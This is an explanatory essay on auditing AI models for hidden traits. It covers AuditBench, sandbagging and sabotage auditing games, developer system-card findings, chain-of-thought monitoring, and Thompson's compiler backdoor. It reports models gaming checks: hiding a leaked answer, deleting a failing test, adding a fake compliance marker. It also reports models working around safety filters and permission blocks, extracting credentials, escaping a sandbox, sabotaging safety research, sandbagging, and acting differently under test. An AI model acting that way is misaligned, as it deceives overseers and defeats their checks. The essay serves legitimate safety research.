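Looking inside a model is worthwhile only if it reveals more than talking to the model does. Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to compare the two approaches. It contains 56 models based on Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model with 70 billion weights. Each has one of 14 planted traits, which range from flattery to secret political loyalties. The researchers planted each trait in some models by training them on 40,000 documents that described it, and in others by training them on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated it. They then trained the models not to confess, using a milder method that taught them to imitate evasive answers and a stricter one that also penalized confessions. Sheshadri and colleagues report that before this training, models trained on documents confessed in response to about 51 per cent of test prompts, and those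 trained on conversations to about 9 per cent. After the stricter method, the rates fell to about 2 and 1 per cent, respectively.

The inspector, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and finished each run with ten guesses about the planted trait. It succeeded if another AI model judged that any of the ten described the trait. With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time.

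The three best tools used a helper model to write a large and varied set of prompts, and none of them examined the inspected model's internals. The first gave the inspected model passages to continue outside the usual chat format, and had a success rate of 58 per cent. The second had the model write the user's side of a conversation, and its rate was 53.2 per cent. In the third, the helper dictated the first words of the model's answer, and the rate was 51.6 per cent. Without the helper, the same techniques were no better than conversation with the model, partly because the inspector seldom used them well.

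Results vary widely between traits, which the averages don't show. In the table, Petri is a program that holds many test conversations and summarizes them for the inspector. The last two rows cover only models trained on documents with the milder method.

| Planted trait | Success with conversation alone | Success with other tools |
|---|---|---|
| Strong concern for animal welfare | 60 of 64 runs | 37 of 64 with Petri |
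| Giving in to whatever the user says | 17 of 64 runs | 41 of 64 with Petri |
| Opposition to AI regulation | 1 of 16 runs | 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, 14 of 16 with an activation oracle, 15 of 16 with continued passages |
| Only praise for researchers from Anthropic | Rarely | 15 of 16 when the model wrote the user's side; no tool for reading internals helped |

The last trait shows up only when the user appears to be an Anthropic employee, and few inspectors would think of posing as one. But a model asked to write the user's messages tended to produce messages like those in its training data, including some from people who said they worked at Anthropic. These messages gave the inspector the idea of posing as an employee.

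The reading tools' success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. For models trained on documents with the milder method, the five tools that used internals raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. When the researchers planted traits through conversations, the rate was about 34 per cent with or without these tools. Against models trained with the stricter method, inspectors who had the tools did between 3 and 4 percentage points worse than those who only talked to the models. Inspectors did worst on models trained on conversations with the stricter method, finding the traits in only 22.2 per cent of runs, averaged over all tools. For this group, 9 of 12 tools did worse than talking alone.

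Extra evidence can make an inspector worse because it takes time and can mislead. One tool altered a model's activations to make it more honest. The altered models often produced false confessions, and inspectors who used this tool succeeded only 22.3 per cent of the time. Inspectors also sometimes failed to use accurate evidence. One model cheated on programming tasks by writing in the expected test answers. A sparse autoencoder identified features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the inspectors then asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

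AuditBench is therefore evidence against relying on today's tools for reading a model's internals, but weaker evidence that the internals contain nothing useful. Claude Haiku 4.5 was a small model from 2025, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable inspectors may get more out of the same tools. Some planted traits may also be too faint to find. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 smaller AuditBench models before testing its method. Each model had to show its trait in more than half of the situations meant to bring it out, and clearly more often than an ordinary model did. Only 7 of the 13 passed. The method worked on all 7, but it may still fail on the other 6, whose traits are less obvious.

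### Telling guilty models from innocent ones

Every AuditBench model has a planted trait, so the benchmark can't measure how often inspectors accuse an innocent model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game, run mainly by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, that included innocent models. The inspectors received five models, two of which sandbagged, meaning they concealed their abilities during tests. The other three performed normally but had odd, harmless habits that the opposing team had added to confuse the inspectors.

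After 160 hours, the inspectors had classified only one of the five models correctly. They wrongly flagged all three models that lacked the planted trait and missed one of the two that had it. They then received another 80 hours and permission to train the models further, and finished with two correct, slightly below the average of 2.5 expected from coin tosses.

Their main tool for reading internals was a probe, which is much simpler than an activation oracle. It multiplies each activation by a fixed number, adds up the results and raises an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold. Researchers choose the numbers by training the probe on labeled examples, such as honest and deceptive statements. A probe correctly detected deception in one of the sandbagging models on many different tasks, although talking to the model had given no reliable sign of it. But probes also raised alarms about innocent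 models because of their odd habits, and the inspectors struggled to set the threshold. Taylor and colleagues tried sparse autoencoders only after the game, when they knew the answers. They saw some promise in the autoencoders but no strong evidence that using them would have changed the result.

Training worked much better than reading. Training on a single correct example of the test task restored the full abilities of both sandbagging models. It also improved some models that were not sandbagging, so it was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Like methods that remove backdoors without finding them, training can make inspection less important. However, the inspector must be free to retrain the model, which a superintelligence would hardly allow a rival to do.

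Inspectors do far better against a model that makes no effort to hide. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. A researcher with an AI assistant sorted all five correctly within the two hours allowed. They relied on each model's behavior in about 2,100 test conversations rather than on its internals. In one conversation, a saboteur wrote in its reasoning that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic.

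Working alone, the AI assistant clearly exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had flagged damning conversations for the other two, but these got lost when it summarized thousands of results, many of which showed other kinds of erratic behavior. The researcher found the damning conversations by reading those with the highest scores for suspicious behavior. An inspector can therefore have conclusive evidence and still write a reassuring report.

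It also helps to know what to look for. Another of Anthropic's AI inspectors received a description of a trait and had to build a test that separated models with the trait from models without it. It succeeded in 88 per cent of runs, though the comparison with the 13 per cent in the Marks game isn't exact, because the traits and tasks were different. A third inspector, which had to look for anything worrying, found 7 of 10 planted traits, but only by producing many suspicious conversations for a person to review. An inspector of a superintelligence would have no description of the fault and no assurance that there was one.

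### Traits that nobody planted

Planted traits let researchers check inspectors' answers, but inspectors ultimately want to understand what ordinary training has produced. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to score explanations of natural behavior. An AI system looks through a model's answers for something unexpected, such as a coding mistake. It then edits the prompt, collects 30 new answers and measures whether the behavior has become more or less common. For example, if misleading names in the code caused the mistake, changing them should prevent it.

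The researchers used these measurements to score the predictions of a second AI model, which was Claude Opus 4.8 in the main tests. It read the original conversation and estimated the probability that a certain edit would change the behavior. Some versions of this predictor could also query a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle or a natural language autoencoder up to five times. None of these tools improved the predictions. This held for two inspected models and three families of predictors, and after repeated attempts to make better use of the tools.

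The tools sometimes found relevant information. In the coding example, one reported that the model was probably generating a random number between a minimum and a maximum, which pointed to the misleading names. But cases in which the tools missed the cause or suggested a wrong one offset these successes. Their reports usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behavior, which were already visible in the conversation, but almost never stated that one caused the other.

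The researchers had chosen all three tools because the tools had helped in earlier games with planted traits, so those games seem to be a poor guide to how well a tool explains natural behavior. The comparison is limited because a coding slip is much simpler than a plan to deceive someone, and a complicated plan may leave clearer traces in the activations. Finding out what a model believes is also a different task from predicting what an edit will do, but an inspector who wants to know how a superintelligence would act in an untested situation faces the second kind of task. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues conclude that claims about causes based on such tools are only suggestive until an experiment confirms them. Developers use the same tools on the models they release, usually without known answers to check the results against.

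Planted traits could be easier to find than natural ones because researchers usually plant them by training a model on one narrow subject. According to research cited by Sheshadri and colleagues, such training changes only a small and easily readable part of a model's internals. A disposition that emerged gradually from trillions of words might be spread much more widely. Karvonen and colleagues tried to reduce this problem in some of their tests by mixing in ordinary conversations, which made up 90 per cent of the training data for the models with secret words. *Would This Change Your Answer?* also notes that results on planted traits can vary a great deal with how researchers trained the model.

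Planted traits could also be harder to find than those that arise in ordinary training, because opponents in a game choose training to defeat inspectors and an ordinary developer has no reason to. Taylor and colleagues note that a model that works out for itself when to sandbag might reveal this in its written reasoning, whereas they trained the policy in directly. But a model with its own reasons to sandbag might adapt to resist attempts to expose it, which theirs could not do. The planted traits in these games came from training on examples, rather than from editing the weights with the cryptographic methods that can make a backdoor impossible to detect in practice.

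### When the inspector is weaker or stronger

These experiments provide little direct evidence about how an inspector's success depends on its ability relative to the model it inspects. None was designed to measure how the success rate changes with the inspector's ability when the planted trait stays the same. In AuditBench, Claude Haiku 4.5 inspected a Llama model. In the later round of the Marks game, Claude Sonnet 4.6 inspected a much older and less capable Claude model, and it needed a special tool to identify the hidden goal reliably without the training data. The human inspectors in the sandbagging game could reason better than a model with 70 billion weights in many ways, but they still did worse than chance.

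In an indirect comparison, Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B, a small model, texts by unknown writers and asked it to identify such things as the writer's native language or the period of a book. For almost all of the 32 phrasings of the questions, it did better when given descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. The activations therefore contained knowledge that the model could not report when asked. Claude Opus 4.8, a far more capable model, was much more accurate than Qwen3-8B from the text alone, so the descriptions had less to add. A strong inspector may thus have less need to look inside a weak system, because it can infer more from what the system reads and writes, but this doesn't help an inspector that is weaker than the system it inspects.

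Most tools that put activations into words start as copies of the model they read, so they are its equals. Copies may have an advantage, since Karvonen and colleagues cite earlier research in which models explained their own internals better than other models could. Two superintelligences from different developers would lack this advantage when reading each other, unless one let the other copy it and retrain the copy. The inspector would then be relying on a copy of the system it distrusts, and would need a way to check the copy's reports.

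Models can also learn to predict their own behavior. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues trained two models, with 8 billion and 397 billion weights, on the results of their prompt-editing experiments. Both became much better at predicting how an edit would change their own answers, including in a type of test not covered in training. To earn trust, a superintelligence might use such training to make its reports about itself more accurate, but an inspector would still need independent evidence that the reports were honest.

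### What an unsuccessful search is worth

An inspector that finds a planted trait has shown that it is there, but one that finds nothing may have missed it. Suppose an inspector never raises a false alarm and starts with a 50 per cent probability that a model has a trait like those in the hardest AuditBench group, where the average success rate was 22.2 per cent. If it searches once and finds nothing, the probability falls only to about 44 per cent. With a success rate of 58 per cent, the best tool's rate across all the models, the probability falls to about 30 per cent.

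Repeating a search has limited value because an inspector's average success rate combines traits that it finds almost every time with others that it almost never finds. If runs were independent, an inspector with a 22.2 per cent success rate would miss a trait 20 times in a row less than 1 per cent of the time. But if the trait is one that the inspector almost never finds, 20 more searches with the same tools will probably miss it too. A different tool may help more than many repetitions, as with the model that praised only Anthropic's researchers.

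The models in these experiments were also far less capable than a superintelligence, and people chose what the models would hide. A superintelligence might choose for itself what to hide, after studying the published results of experiments like these.

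## What developers find when they look inside their strongest models

Some developers now examine a new model's internals as well as its behavior before releasing it, though they have no planted trait to check their findings against. They publish some of the results in system cards, which are documents that describe how they tested a model.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at breaking into computers that the company offered it only to selected partners for defensive work. Anthropic judged it the best-aligned model it had released, but also the one that probably posed the greatest risk from misalignment. The risk is greater because a more capable model can do more damage when it goes wrong, and because people give it harder jobs with less supervision.

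Anthropic's inspectors used sparse autoencoders and an "activation verbalizer", the half of a natural language autoencoder that describes activations in words. They also used steering, which means adding or subtracting a pattern in a model's activations to see how its behavior changes.

### A leaked answer

An early version of Mythos Preview had instructions not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. While fixing another problem, it wrote a search that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. It submitted the leaked number without disclosing the leak, and widened the margin of error so that the answer would not look suspicious.

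Anthropic concluded that the search was probably an accident but that the model knew it was being deceptive in what it did next. No worrying feature was active when the model wrote the search, but features related to cheating and to having privileged information became strongly active once the answer appeared. Features related to avoiding suspicion were active while the model chose the margin of error, and the verbalizer produced the sentence "I need to avoid looking like I knew the ground truth".

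The written reasoning already supported the second conclusion, since the model had written that the range should be "tight but not implausibly tight", so the verbalizer may partly have been repeating that text. The first conclusion relies on the absence of a feature, which is weaker evidence than it seems.

In another episode, Mythos Preview had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke a different test, so it deleted that test's file and reported success without mentioning the deletion. The model never wrote about grading, but on about 10 per cent of the tokens the verbalizer described thoughts about a grader. The sparse autoencoder showed no feature for graders. Anthropic was inclined to trust the verbalizer's descriptions and suspected that the autoencoder was too small to have learned the feature, which is reasonable because the model's instructions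 had mentioned a reward. But an autoencoder that lacks a feature for graders might also lack the feature that would have shown the database search to be deliberate.

The two tools also gave different impressions of a third case, in which a safety filter stopped the model from writing a dangerous setting into a script. The model agreed that the filter was right, then planned a way around it. Features related to secrecy and policy violations were active, but the verbalizer described the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic reconciled the two by suggesting that the model represented itself as getting around a check but did not consider this wrong.

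### Motives the model did not write down

Internal evidence is more useful when the text gives no motive. Mythos Preview once had to complete a task without macros, Python or scripts. It used macros anyway and put an unused variable, `No_macro_used=True`, at the top of its script. The verbalizer described the line as a "compliance marker" that might fool an automatic check. This explanation is convincing, but a programmer could have guessed it from the script. Anthropic did not test whether thoughts about a grader caused the model to add the line.

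Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, has examples that are harder to guess from outside. In one, the model was auditing expenses and noticed that two overlapping rules would count the same receipt twice. It wrote that it would include both charges and mention the overlap. At the same point, descriptions of its activations included "maybe the grader is lenient", although nothing in the task mentioned a grader. Its final report gave the double-counted total without mentioning the overlap.

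In another case, Opus 5 tried to delete rows from a company's live database, and a policy blocked it. It considered handing the job back to the user but used a workaround without asking. The descriptions suggested that, just before it acted, it wrongly believed the user had already approved. If that reading is right, the model was mistaken about its permission rather than knowingly defying the user, which would call for a different remedy. Its developer could not have told the difference from the model's actions alone.

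These examples come mostly from an early snapshot of Opus 5 and from conversations that Anthropic's behavioral monitoring had already flagged. The tools helped explain misconduct that other methods had found, so they offer little reassurance about misconduct those methods missed.

Anthropic had used internals more ambitiously during the training of Mythos Preview. It sampled transcripts and flagged those in which a worrying feature was more active than in about 99 per cent of a comparison set. In one flagged transcript, the model had been asked to delete some files, but a bug had left it without a tool for doing so. It emptied the files instead, and a feature for guilt was active as it did. Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems found this way, but never trained the model directly on the feature readings. Doing so might have taught the model to suppress the features without changing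 its behaviour.

### Removing the suspicion of a test

A model may behave better when it knows it is being tested. To check whether Mythos Preview suspected this, Anthropic applied the verbalizer at the start of each of the model's turns in the main behavioral tests. The model showed signs of suspecting a test in 7.6 per cent of turns, mostly without mentioning it. Unspoken suspicion appeared in about 29 per cent of conversations.

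Only seven of about 2,700 turns of real programming work inside Anthropic showed the same signs. This suggests that the model often noticed a difference between tests and real work, though the tests also contained far more dramatic situations. A simpler probe for suspicion agreed only weakly with the verbalizer, so the exact percentages are not very reliable.

The inspectors then tried to remove the model's suspicion that it was being tested. They recorded its activations on prompts in which an AI recognizes that it is in a test, and on similar prompts in which it does not. The difference between the two sets gave them a pattern for test awareness. They repeated the tests while subtracting this pattern, scaled to about a tenth of the length of a typical activation, from the model's activations. A much stronger change would have made the output unusable.

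With its suspicion suppressed, an early version of Mythos Preview cooperated more often with people who wanted to misuse it. Deception rose slightly, but no conversation scored above 4 out of 10 for it. The model still misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 did normally. Anthropic concluded that it had "a reasonably comprehensive understanding" of how the model behaves in unusual cases.

This is the best use of internal access in either card, because it bears directly on how a model would act when it thinks nobody is checking. A black-box tester can make a test more realistic but cannot remove the model's suspicion that it is being tested. Anthropic also subtracted unrelated patterns, which had smaller effects, so the result probably isn't explained by the damage that any such change does to a model. But the pattern for tests might overlap with one for caution, so the model may have become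 more helpful to criminals because it was less careful, rather than because it no longer thought it was being tested.

### From a label to a prediction

Other steering experiments show why identifying a feature is not enough to predict what a model will do. A user asked Mythos Preview to submit some code, but the model lacked the credentials to sign it and eventually tried to extract them from another running program's memory. A feature that Anthropic had labeled "unsafe and risky code" was active at several points.

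When Anthropic strengthened this feature, the model more often stopped and refused to go on. Weakening the feature also made the model search less for credentials, apparently because the model no longer generated the idea. In some other situations, a moderate increase made misconduct more common and a larger one made it rarer. Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both a risky action and disapproval of it.

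Emotions also had surprising effects. Patterns for feeling peaceful or relaxed made the model deliberate less and take destructive actions more often, while patterns for frustration and paranoia did the opposite. Calm and an absence of thoughts about danger would be poor evidence to an inspector that a superintelligence is safe.

In June Anthropic reported that Mythos 5, a later model, also appears to be aware that its reckless actions are transgressive as it takes them. So showing that a system can recognize wrong actions does not establish that it will avoid them.

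Anthropic found it hard to explain from a model's internals why some bad habits became more common during training. In some cases, a simple text search of the training data worked better because it found examples that had rewarded the same behavior.

### What the overall verdicts rest on

Before letting its staff use Mythos Preview widely, Anthropic spent 24 hours checking it for dangerous goals. It ran about a dozen groups of tests in parallel, including one that suppressed the model's suspicion of being tested. Anthropic found no evidence of a coherent harmful goal and allowed the wider internal use.

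The most worrying behavior appeared only after the 24-hour check, when employees used the model under monitoring. In one exercise, a simulated user told it to break out of a sealed test computer and contact a researcher. It did so, then posted details of its method on several public websites without being asked. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all involving early versions. The check missed such behavior partly because long working sessions are hard to simulate and the worst actions were rare.

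Anthropic still believes that these versions were using forbidden means to finish their assigned tasks, not pursuing a secret goal. The internal evidence fits this, but most of the support comes from the models' behavior. They used the access they gained to complete the task, and monitoring found no long-term deception. Anthropic restricted the model's release because of its hacking ability, which the company had measured with ordinary tests.

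The verdict that Opus 5 poses "very low" alignment risk also depends heavily on evidence from the model's behavior. Anthropic ran about 1,000 automated investigations, each containing many conversations, and reviewed summaries of about 1.5 million training episodes. It used the internal analysis mainly to judge how far it could trust those results.

These verdicts also assume the model is not very good at deceiving its testers. In an earlier report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic did not believe the model could deceive well enough to invalidate the evidence. Anthropic tests this assumption by instructing models to misbehave without getting caught. In one test, Opus 5 completed a harmful side task unnoticed about 4 to 5 per cent of the time. In another, Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to take a certain action 1 per cent of the time, an ability a model could use to misbehave too rarely for testers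 to notice. Without help in generating random numbers, Mythos Preview never took the action in 4,000 attempts, when it should have done so about 40 times.

According to the Opus 5 card, Anthropic could no longer trust its behavioral evidence if a model became too good at such tasks. A superintelligence presumably would be too good at them, so the argument for trusting today's models would fail, and the inspector would have to rely much more on the model's internals.

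### How much of a model can be put into words

A verbalizer produces a description of any activation, whether or not the model could have given that description itself. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the internal states that a model is able to put into words. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how an activation affects what the model will eventually write. A Jacobian is a table of rates of change. If h is an activation and y is the model's later output, the lens is based on

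average of ∂y/∂h over many contexts

where ∂y/∂h is how much the output changes when the activation changes slightly. On a single text, this rate depends on the details of the text. Averaging leaves the effects that an activation usually has. Suppose one pattern tends to make the word "copper" more likely later on, whatever the model is reading. The lens then treats that pattern as the thought of copper, even at moments when the model isn't about to write the word.

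Gurnee and colleagues call the set of such patterns the J-space and compare it to a theory of the human brain. To explain the comparison, Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) notes that people are unaware of the circuits that adjust their posture but can describe a plan to go shopping, change it and reason about it. In the theory, thoughts like the shopping plan occupy a "global workspace" that many parts of the brain can use. Bownds (2026), in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, summarizes the paper as claiming that language models have developed something that functions like this workspace, while most processing remains automatic and inaccessible. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, write that the reportable part of the processing lies within a band of the network's middle layers.

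Deceiving people over many steps probably requires deliberate reasoning. If that reasoning has to pass through the J-space, inspectors know where to look for it. But an ingrained habit could produce misconduct without passing through the J-space, much as people shift their weight without thinking about it.

The averaging also makes the lens miss some patterns. If a pattern makes a word more likely in half of all contexts and less likely by the same amount in the other half, its average effect is zero. A pattern that matters only in one rare situation, as a backdoor's trigger might, contributes almost nothing to the average. And the lens finds only what the model could express in words, so it would not help with the alien concepts that Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to use.

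### Written reasoning

Most leading models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Anyone with access to it can read it without special tools, so it can partly substitute for inspecting the weights.

A model's written reasoning often reveals things that its answer hides. During training, Opus 5 faced a puzzle about folding a cube and wrote in its reasoning that the typical answer was B. It then gave the user a geometrical argument for B that it had never worked through. In another case, its instructions told it not to fetch web pages with a certain command. It wrote in its reasoning that the rule was unambiguous, but then argued itself into a narrower reading, used the command and did not tell the user.

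But a model can leave its real reasons out of what it writes. When Opus 5 had to estimate how likely some code was to work, it settled on 0.85 several times in its reasoning, then answered 0.82 without explaining the change. The thoughts about lenient graders also did not appear in its text. Anthropic observed that an early version of Mythos Preview could do substantially more reasoning within a single pass through the network, without writing anything down, which makes hidden strategic thinking more plausible.

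In 2025 several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a paper that called written reasoning a valuable but "fragile" way of monitoring AI, Gizmodo reported. OpenAI now reports that this monitoring has become less reliable with GPT-6 Astra, and that developers need additional ways to audit models. Astra uses looped Transformers, a design that passes activations through the same layers repeatedly so a model can do more thinking between words. The experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent. They expected other companies to take the technique further, until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning.

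If that happens, tools for reading activations will have to replace the written text rather than supplement it. So far, developers have often used the text to check whether those tools are right.

### Models that help inspect models

Anthropic used tools based on Claude Opus 4.8 to summarize 1.5 million training episodes from Opus 5, too many for people to read. Claude models read about 400 of them in full, or roughly one in 4,000, and a person checked the claims that seemed important. A Claude model also examined Opus 5's activations, and another grouped the findings before people reviewed them. The verbalizer used on Mythos Preview was a trained copy of an earlier version of that model.

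Anthropic also asked Mythos 5 to review a nearly final draft of its alignment assessment of Opus 5. Mythos 5 could read many of the company's internal discussions and send other AI agents to look things up. It called the draft honest and often self-critical, but found two main shortcomings. The draft did not discuss how Opus 5 behaved when directing other agents, although early measurements suggested it sometimes passed on their claims without checking them. The draft also understated how often Opus 5 made confident claims and later withdrew them. Anthropic considered the review broadly reasonable and revised the text.

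This help was useful, and an outsider without access to those discussions could not have given it. But Mythos 5 was comparing the draft with what Anthropic's staff believed, so it could catch the company leaving out a known problem and would miss any problem that nobody there had noticed.

### What outsiders have checked

The UK AI Security Institute tested Opus 5 before its release, with full access to its written reasoning. The institute's account, which Anthropic printed word for word, does not mention access to weights or activations. The institute tested whether the model would sabotage research on AI safety, first in ordinary research tasks and then by starting it partway through a transcript in which it was already sabotaging the research. In the ordinary tasks, Opus 5 never did so. The table compares it with earlier Claude models. The last column is from a separate test of whether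 a model could tell real work from an artificial imitation, in which guessing would score 50 per cent.

| Model | Continued the sabotage | Reasoning and output did not match | Told real work from imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 1.7% | 5.0% | 84% |
| Opus 4.7 | 0.8% | 2.7% | 72% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.8% | 5.4% | 86% |
| Mythos 5 | 13.6% | 15.6% | 88% |
| Opus 5 | 0.1% | 1.6% | 95% |

Opus 5 had the best record in the first two columns but was also the best at recognizing an imitation, so the institute could not be confident that the good results reflect how it behaves in real use. The institute's methods kept open mentions of testing down to 9.8 per cent in the ordinary tasks, but a model may act on a suspicion it does not mention. To check for unspoken suspicion, the institute would need the kind of internal access that Anthropic used on Mythos Preview.

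Mythos 5, which reviewed Anthropic's assessment of Opus 5, was by far the most willing to continue the sabotage. This is a reason to want a second reviewer, though it does not show that Mythos 5's review was dishonest.

The institute's tests thus support some of Anthropic's conclusions about behavior, but they do not confirm what Anthropic says Opus 5 was thinking when it double-counted a receipt or deleted a user's data. The research on the J-space has had more outside attention. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop global workspace theory, wrote their commentary at Anthropic's invitation. They exchanged several rounds of questions with Jack Lindsey, one of the researchers, and the paper changed partly in response. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an openly available model, so outsiders can test the lens, but they cannot repeat the experiments on Claude unless Anthropic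 lets them see Claude's activations.

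## Who checks the interpreter

An inspector that can't understand a system's code needs an interpreter, and Anthropic's inspectors used AI as theirs. But an interpreter that can understand a superintelligence may be about as complicated as the superintelligence, in which case the inspector can't understand the interpreter either. Asking another AI to vouch for the interpreter would give the inspector a third system it can't understand.

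An interpreter may also be a chain of several parts, where each link has its own limits. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) treats the monitoring of written reasoning as a chain from the model's computation to the text it writes, and then to the monitor that reads the text. If the model acts in the world, the chain continues to its actions and to whatever monitors them.

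An inspector with only one interpreter is in much the same position as the judge in "consultancy" experiments, where one adviser argues for an answer and a weaker judge asks questions before deciding. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, judges were less accurate in this arrangement than when two advisers argued for opposite answers, at least when the single adviser had to defend the wrong answer half the time. When the advisers were people, many of the judges' mistakes happened because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

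### Thompson's compiler

In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson (1984) showed how a program can contain a backdoor that appears nowhere in its source code.

A compiler turns source code into machine code, called a binary. Programmers write the C compiler in C itself, so they need an existing compiler to translate each new version.

Thompson first explained how a binary can contain something that its source doesn't. Suppose programmers want the compiler to recognize `\v` as a vertical tab, which is character number 11. They write 11 into the compiler's source and compile it. The new binary handles `\v` correctly, so they can replace the 11 in the source with `\v`. The number is then no longer in the source, but each new binary gets it from the binary that compiled it.

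A backdoor can spread in the same way. Thompson changed the compiler so that whenever it compiled the Unix login program, the result accepted the correct password and also one that he knew. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this change, so he added a second one, which made the compiler recognize its own source and insert both changes into the result. He could then compile this version once and delete both changes from the source. The source of both programs would look clean, but every new compiler would still contain the two changes and put the backdoor into the login program.

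Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code protects people from untrusted code, and that they can trust only code they wrote entirely themselves. He said he could have put the backdoor in any other program that handles programs, or even in the instructions built into a chip, where it would be almost impossible to detect.

Thompson got the idea for the attack from an Air Force report on the security of Multics, an early operating system. *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2010) attributes the report to Karger and Schell. According to Wheeler, Thompson tried the attack on another group at Bell Labs, who never detected it. His version also tampered with the disassembler, the program that turns a binary back into readable instructions, so the group's own tool for interpreting the code hid the attack.

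An AI that helps to train its successor is in a similar position to the compiler. *Is a Self-Iterating AGI Vulnerable to Thompson-style Trojans?* describes a hypothetical overseer that asks a model what it values, objects to the answer and tells the model to correct those values in the next version. The model could change the successor's values, or it could just train the successor to give a more acceptable answer and to pass the deception on. The overseer would hear the same answer in both cases.

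The comparison is inexact because Thompson's compiler could copy its backdoor perfectly, whereas a trait that a model plants by training may not survive. But Thompson had to remove the evidence from the source, and a model has less to remove because nobody can read the weights. An interpreter can also mislead an inspector without being malicious, if it overlooks the same faults every time.

### The verifier at the end of the chain

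*Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (Yampolskiy 2016; journal version 2017) proposes studying verifiers as mathematical objects. Its list includes individual mathematicians, the mathematical community, proof-checking programs, people assisted by such programs, and hypothetical superintelligent verifiers. Such people and programs make mistakes, and Yampolskiy cites an estimate that at least a third of mathematical publications contain errors. Each verifier therefore needs another to check it, and the chain typically ends with one person, whose brain nobody can verify.

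Having a verifier check itself doesn't solve the problem, because an error in it might cause it to wrongly report that it is correct. Self-checking also runs into limits like the Löbian obstacle, which prevents an agent from proving that its own proofs are reliable.

Yampolskiy concludes that people can become more and more confident in a proof or a program but never certain. He then argues that AI is unverifiable because an AI can itself serve as a verifier, and every verifier needs another to verify it. He is right about certainty, but the same argument applies to a pocket calculator, which people still have good reason to trust, so it shows little about superintelligence in particular.

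He also expects that probabilistic methods can give people "as much assurance as we are willing to pay for". That is true only if each additional check can catch something the earlier ones missed. A thousand checks with Thompson's disassembler would have taken more work than one and revealed nothing more.

### A theorem about towers of supervisors

Gumbau Mezquita has tried to formalize the regress as a theorem. He imagines a tower of AIs, with the one people want to control at the bottom. A second AI verifies that the first is safe, a third verifies the second, and so on. He proves that no tower of finite height gives an unconditional guarantee that the bottom system will stay safe.

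The proof applies his earlier result about self-modification to every supervisor. No algorithm can decide in general whether a supervisor that rewrites itself will still do its job correctly after the next rewrite. Adding another supervisor raises the same question about the new one, and nothing supervises the one at the top. In his view, a supervisor weaker than the system will miss some violations, while one strong enough to catch them all is a general AI whose future behavior nobody can certify.

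Like that earlier result, the theorem assumes that systems modify themselves in ways that can turn a safe program into an unsafe one. A supervisor doesn't need to do this. Its developer can freeze its code or permit only a few kinds of change, and Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the theorem need not apply then. Losing some ability to improve matters less for a supervisor than for an AI that people want to become more capable. The main drawback is that a frozen supervisor may fall behind the system it supervises, and then somebody has to check its replacement.

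He also argues that an adequate supervisor must be Turing-complete, meaning that it can carry out any computation given enough time and memory, and concludes that it must be a general AI. This doesn't follow, because a supervisor could be Turing-complete without being highly capable. A laptop with enough time and memory could also carry out any computation, and it isn't intelligent. A supervisor may not even need to be Turing-complete, since a proof checker goes through a finite list of steps and stops.

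His argument against weak supervisors has a different gap. It concerns a verifier that judges a system only by its behavior on a fixed set of inputs, and he claims that any verifier that finishes must work this way. That is true of a verifier that only runs the system, but a proof about the system's code can cover every input at once, as with the program that multiplies any number by zero.

The theorem is still a good reason not to build a tower of AIs that are all free to rewrite themselves. It doesn't rule out towers of frozen supervisors or a proof about one particular supervisor. Gumbau Mezquita himself writes that whether a particular system ever goes wrong is an empirical question.

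### A checker that people can read

A regress of verifiers is harmless if each one is much simpler than what it checks, because the chain soon reaches a verifier that a person can understand. The best example is a small proof checker, which a person can read in full however long the proof is.

Having the system supply the proof helps most when the inspector is weaker than the system, because finding the proof is harder than checking it. Two equally capable systems can also use this method, since each can read the checker and neither has to trust the other's tools. A builder can require the same kind of proof from its successor. An inspector stronger than the system may be able to find the proof without the system's help.

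However, Thompson's attack could compromise the checker even if a person has read its source code. The compiler that translated the checker might have inserted a line that accepts one particular false proof. Wheeler explains that switching to a language that another program runs directly doesn't help, because that program is also machine code. The checker also needs a specification to check proofs against, and nobody has one for trustworthiness.

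### Comparing independent interpreters

Thompson's attack works because his victims have only one compiler. Wheeler describes a test called diverse double-compiling, which uses a second compiler. He credits the idea to Henry Spencer, who posted it online in 1998.

Suppose an inspector has a suspect compiler, A, together with what is supposed to be its source code. The inspector takes a different compiler, T, and does the following:

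1. Compile A's source with T. The result, B, will probably look quite different from A, because T translates in its own way. But if the source is accurate, B should do exactly the same job as A.
2. Compile A's source again, this time with B. Since B should translate just as A does, the output should be identical to A, bit for bit.

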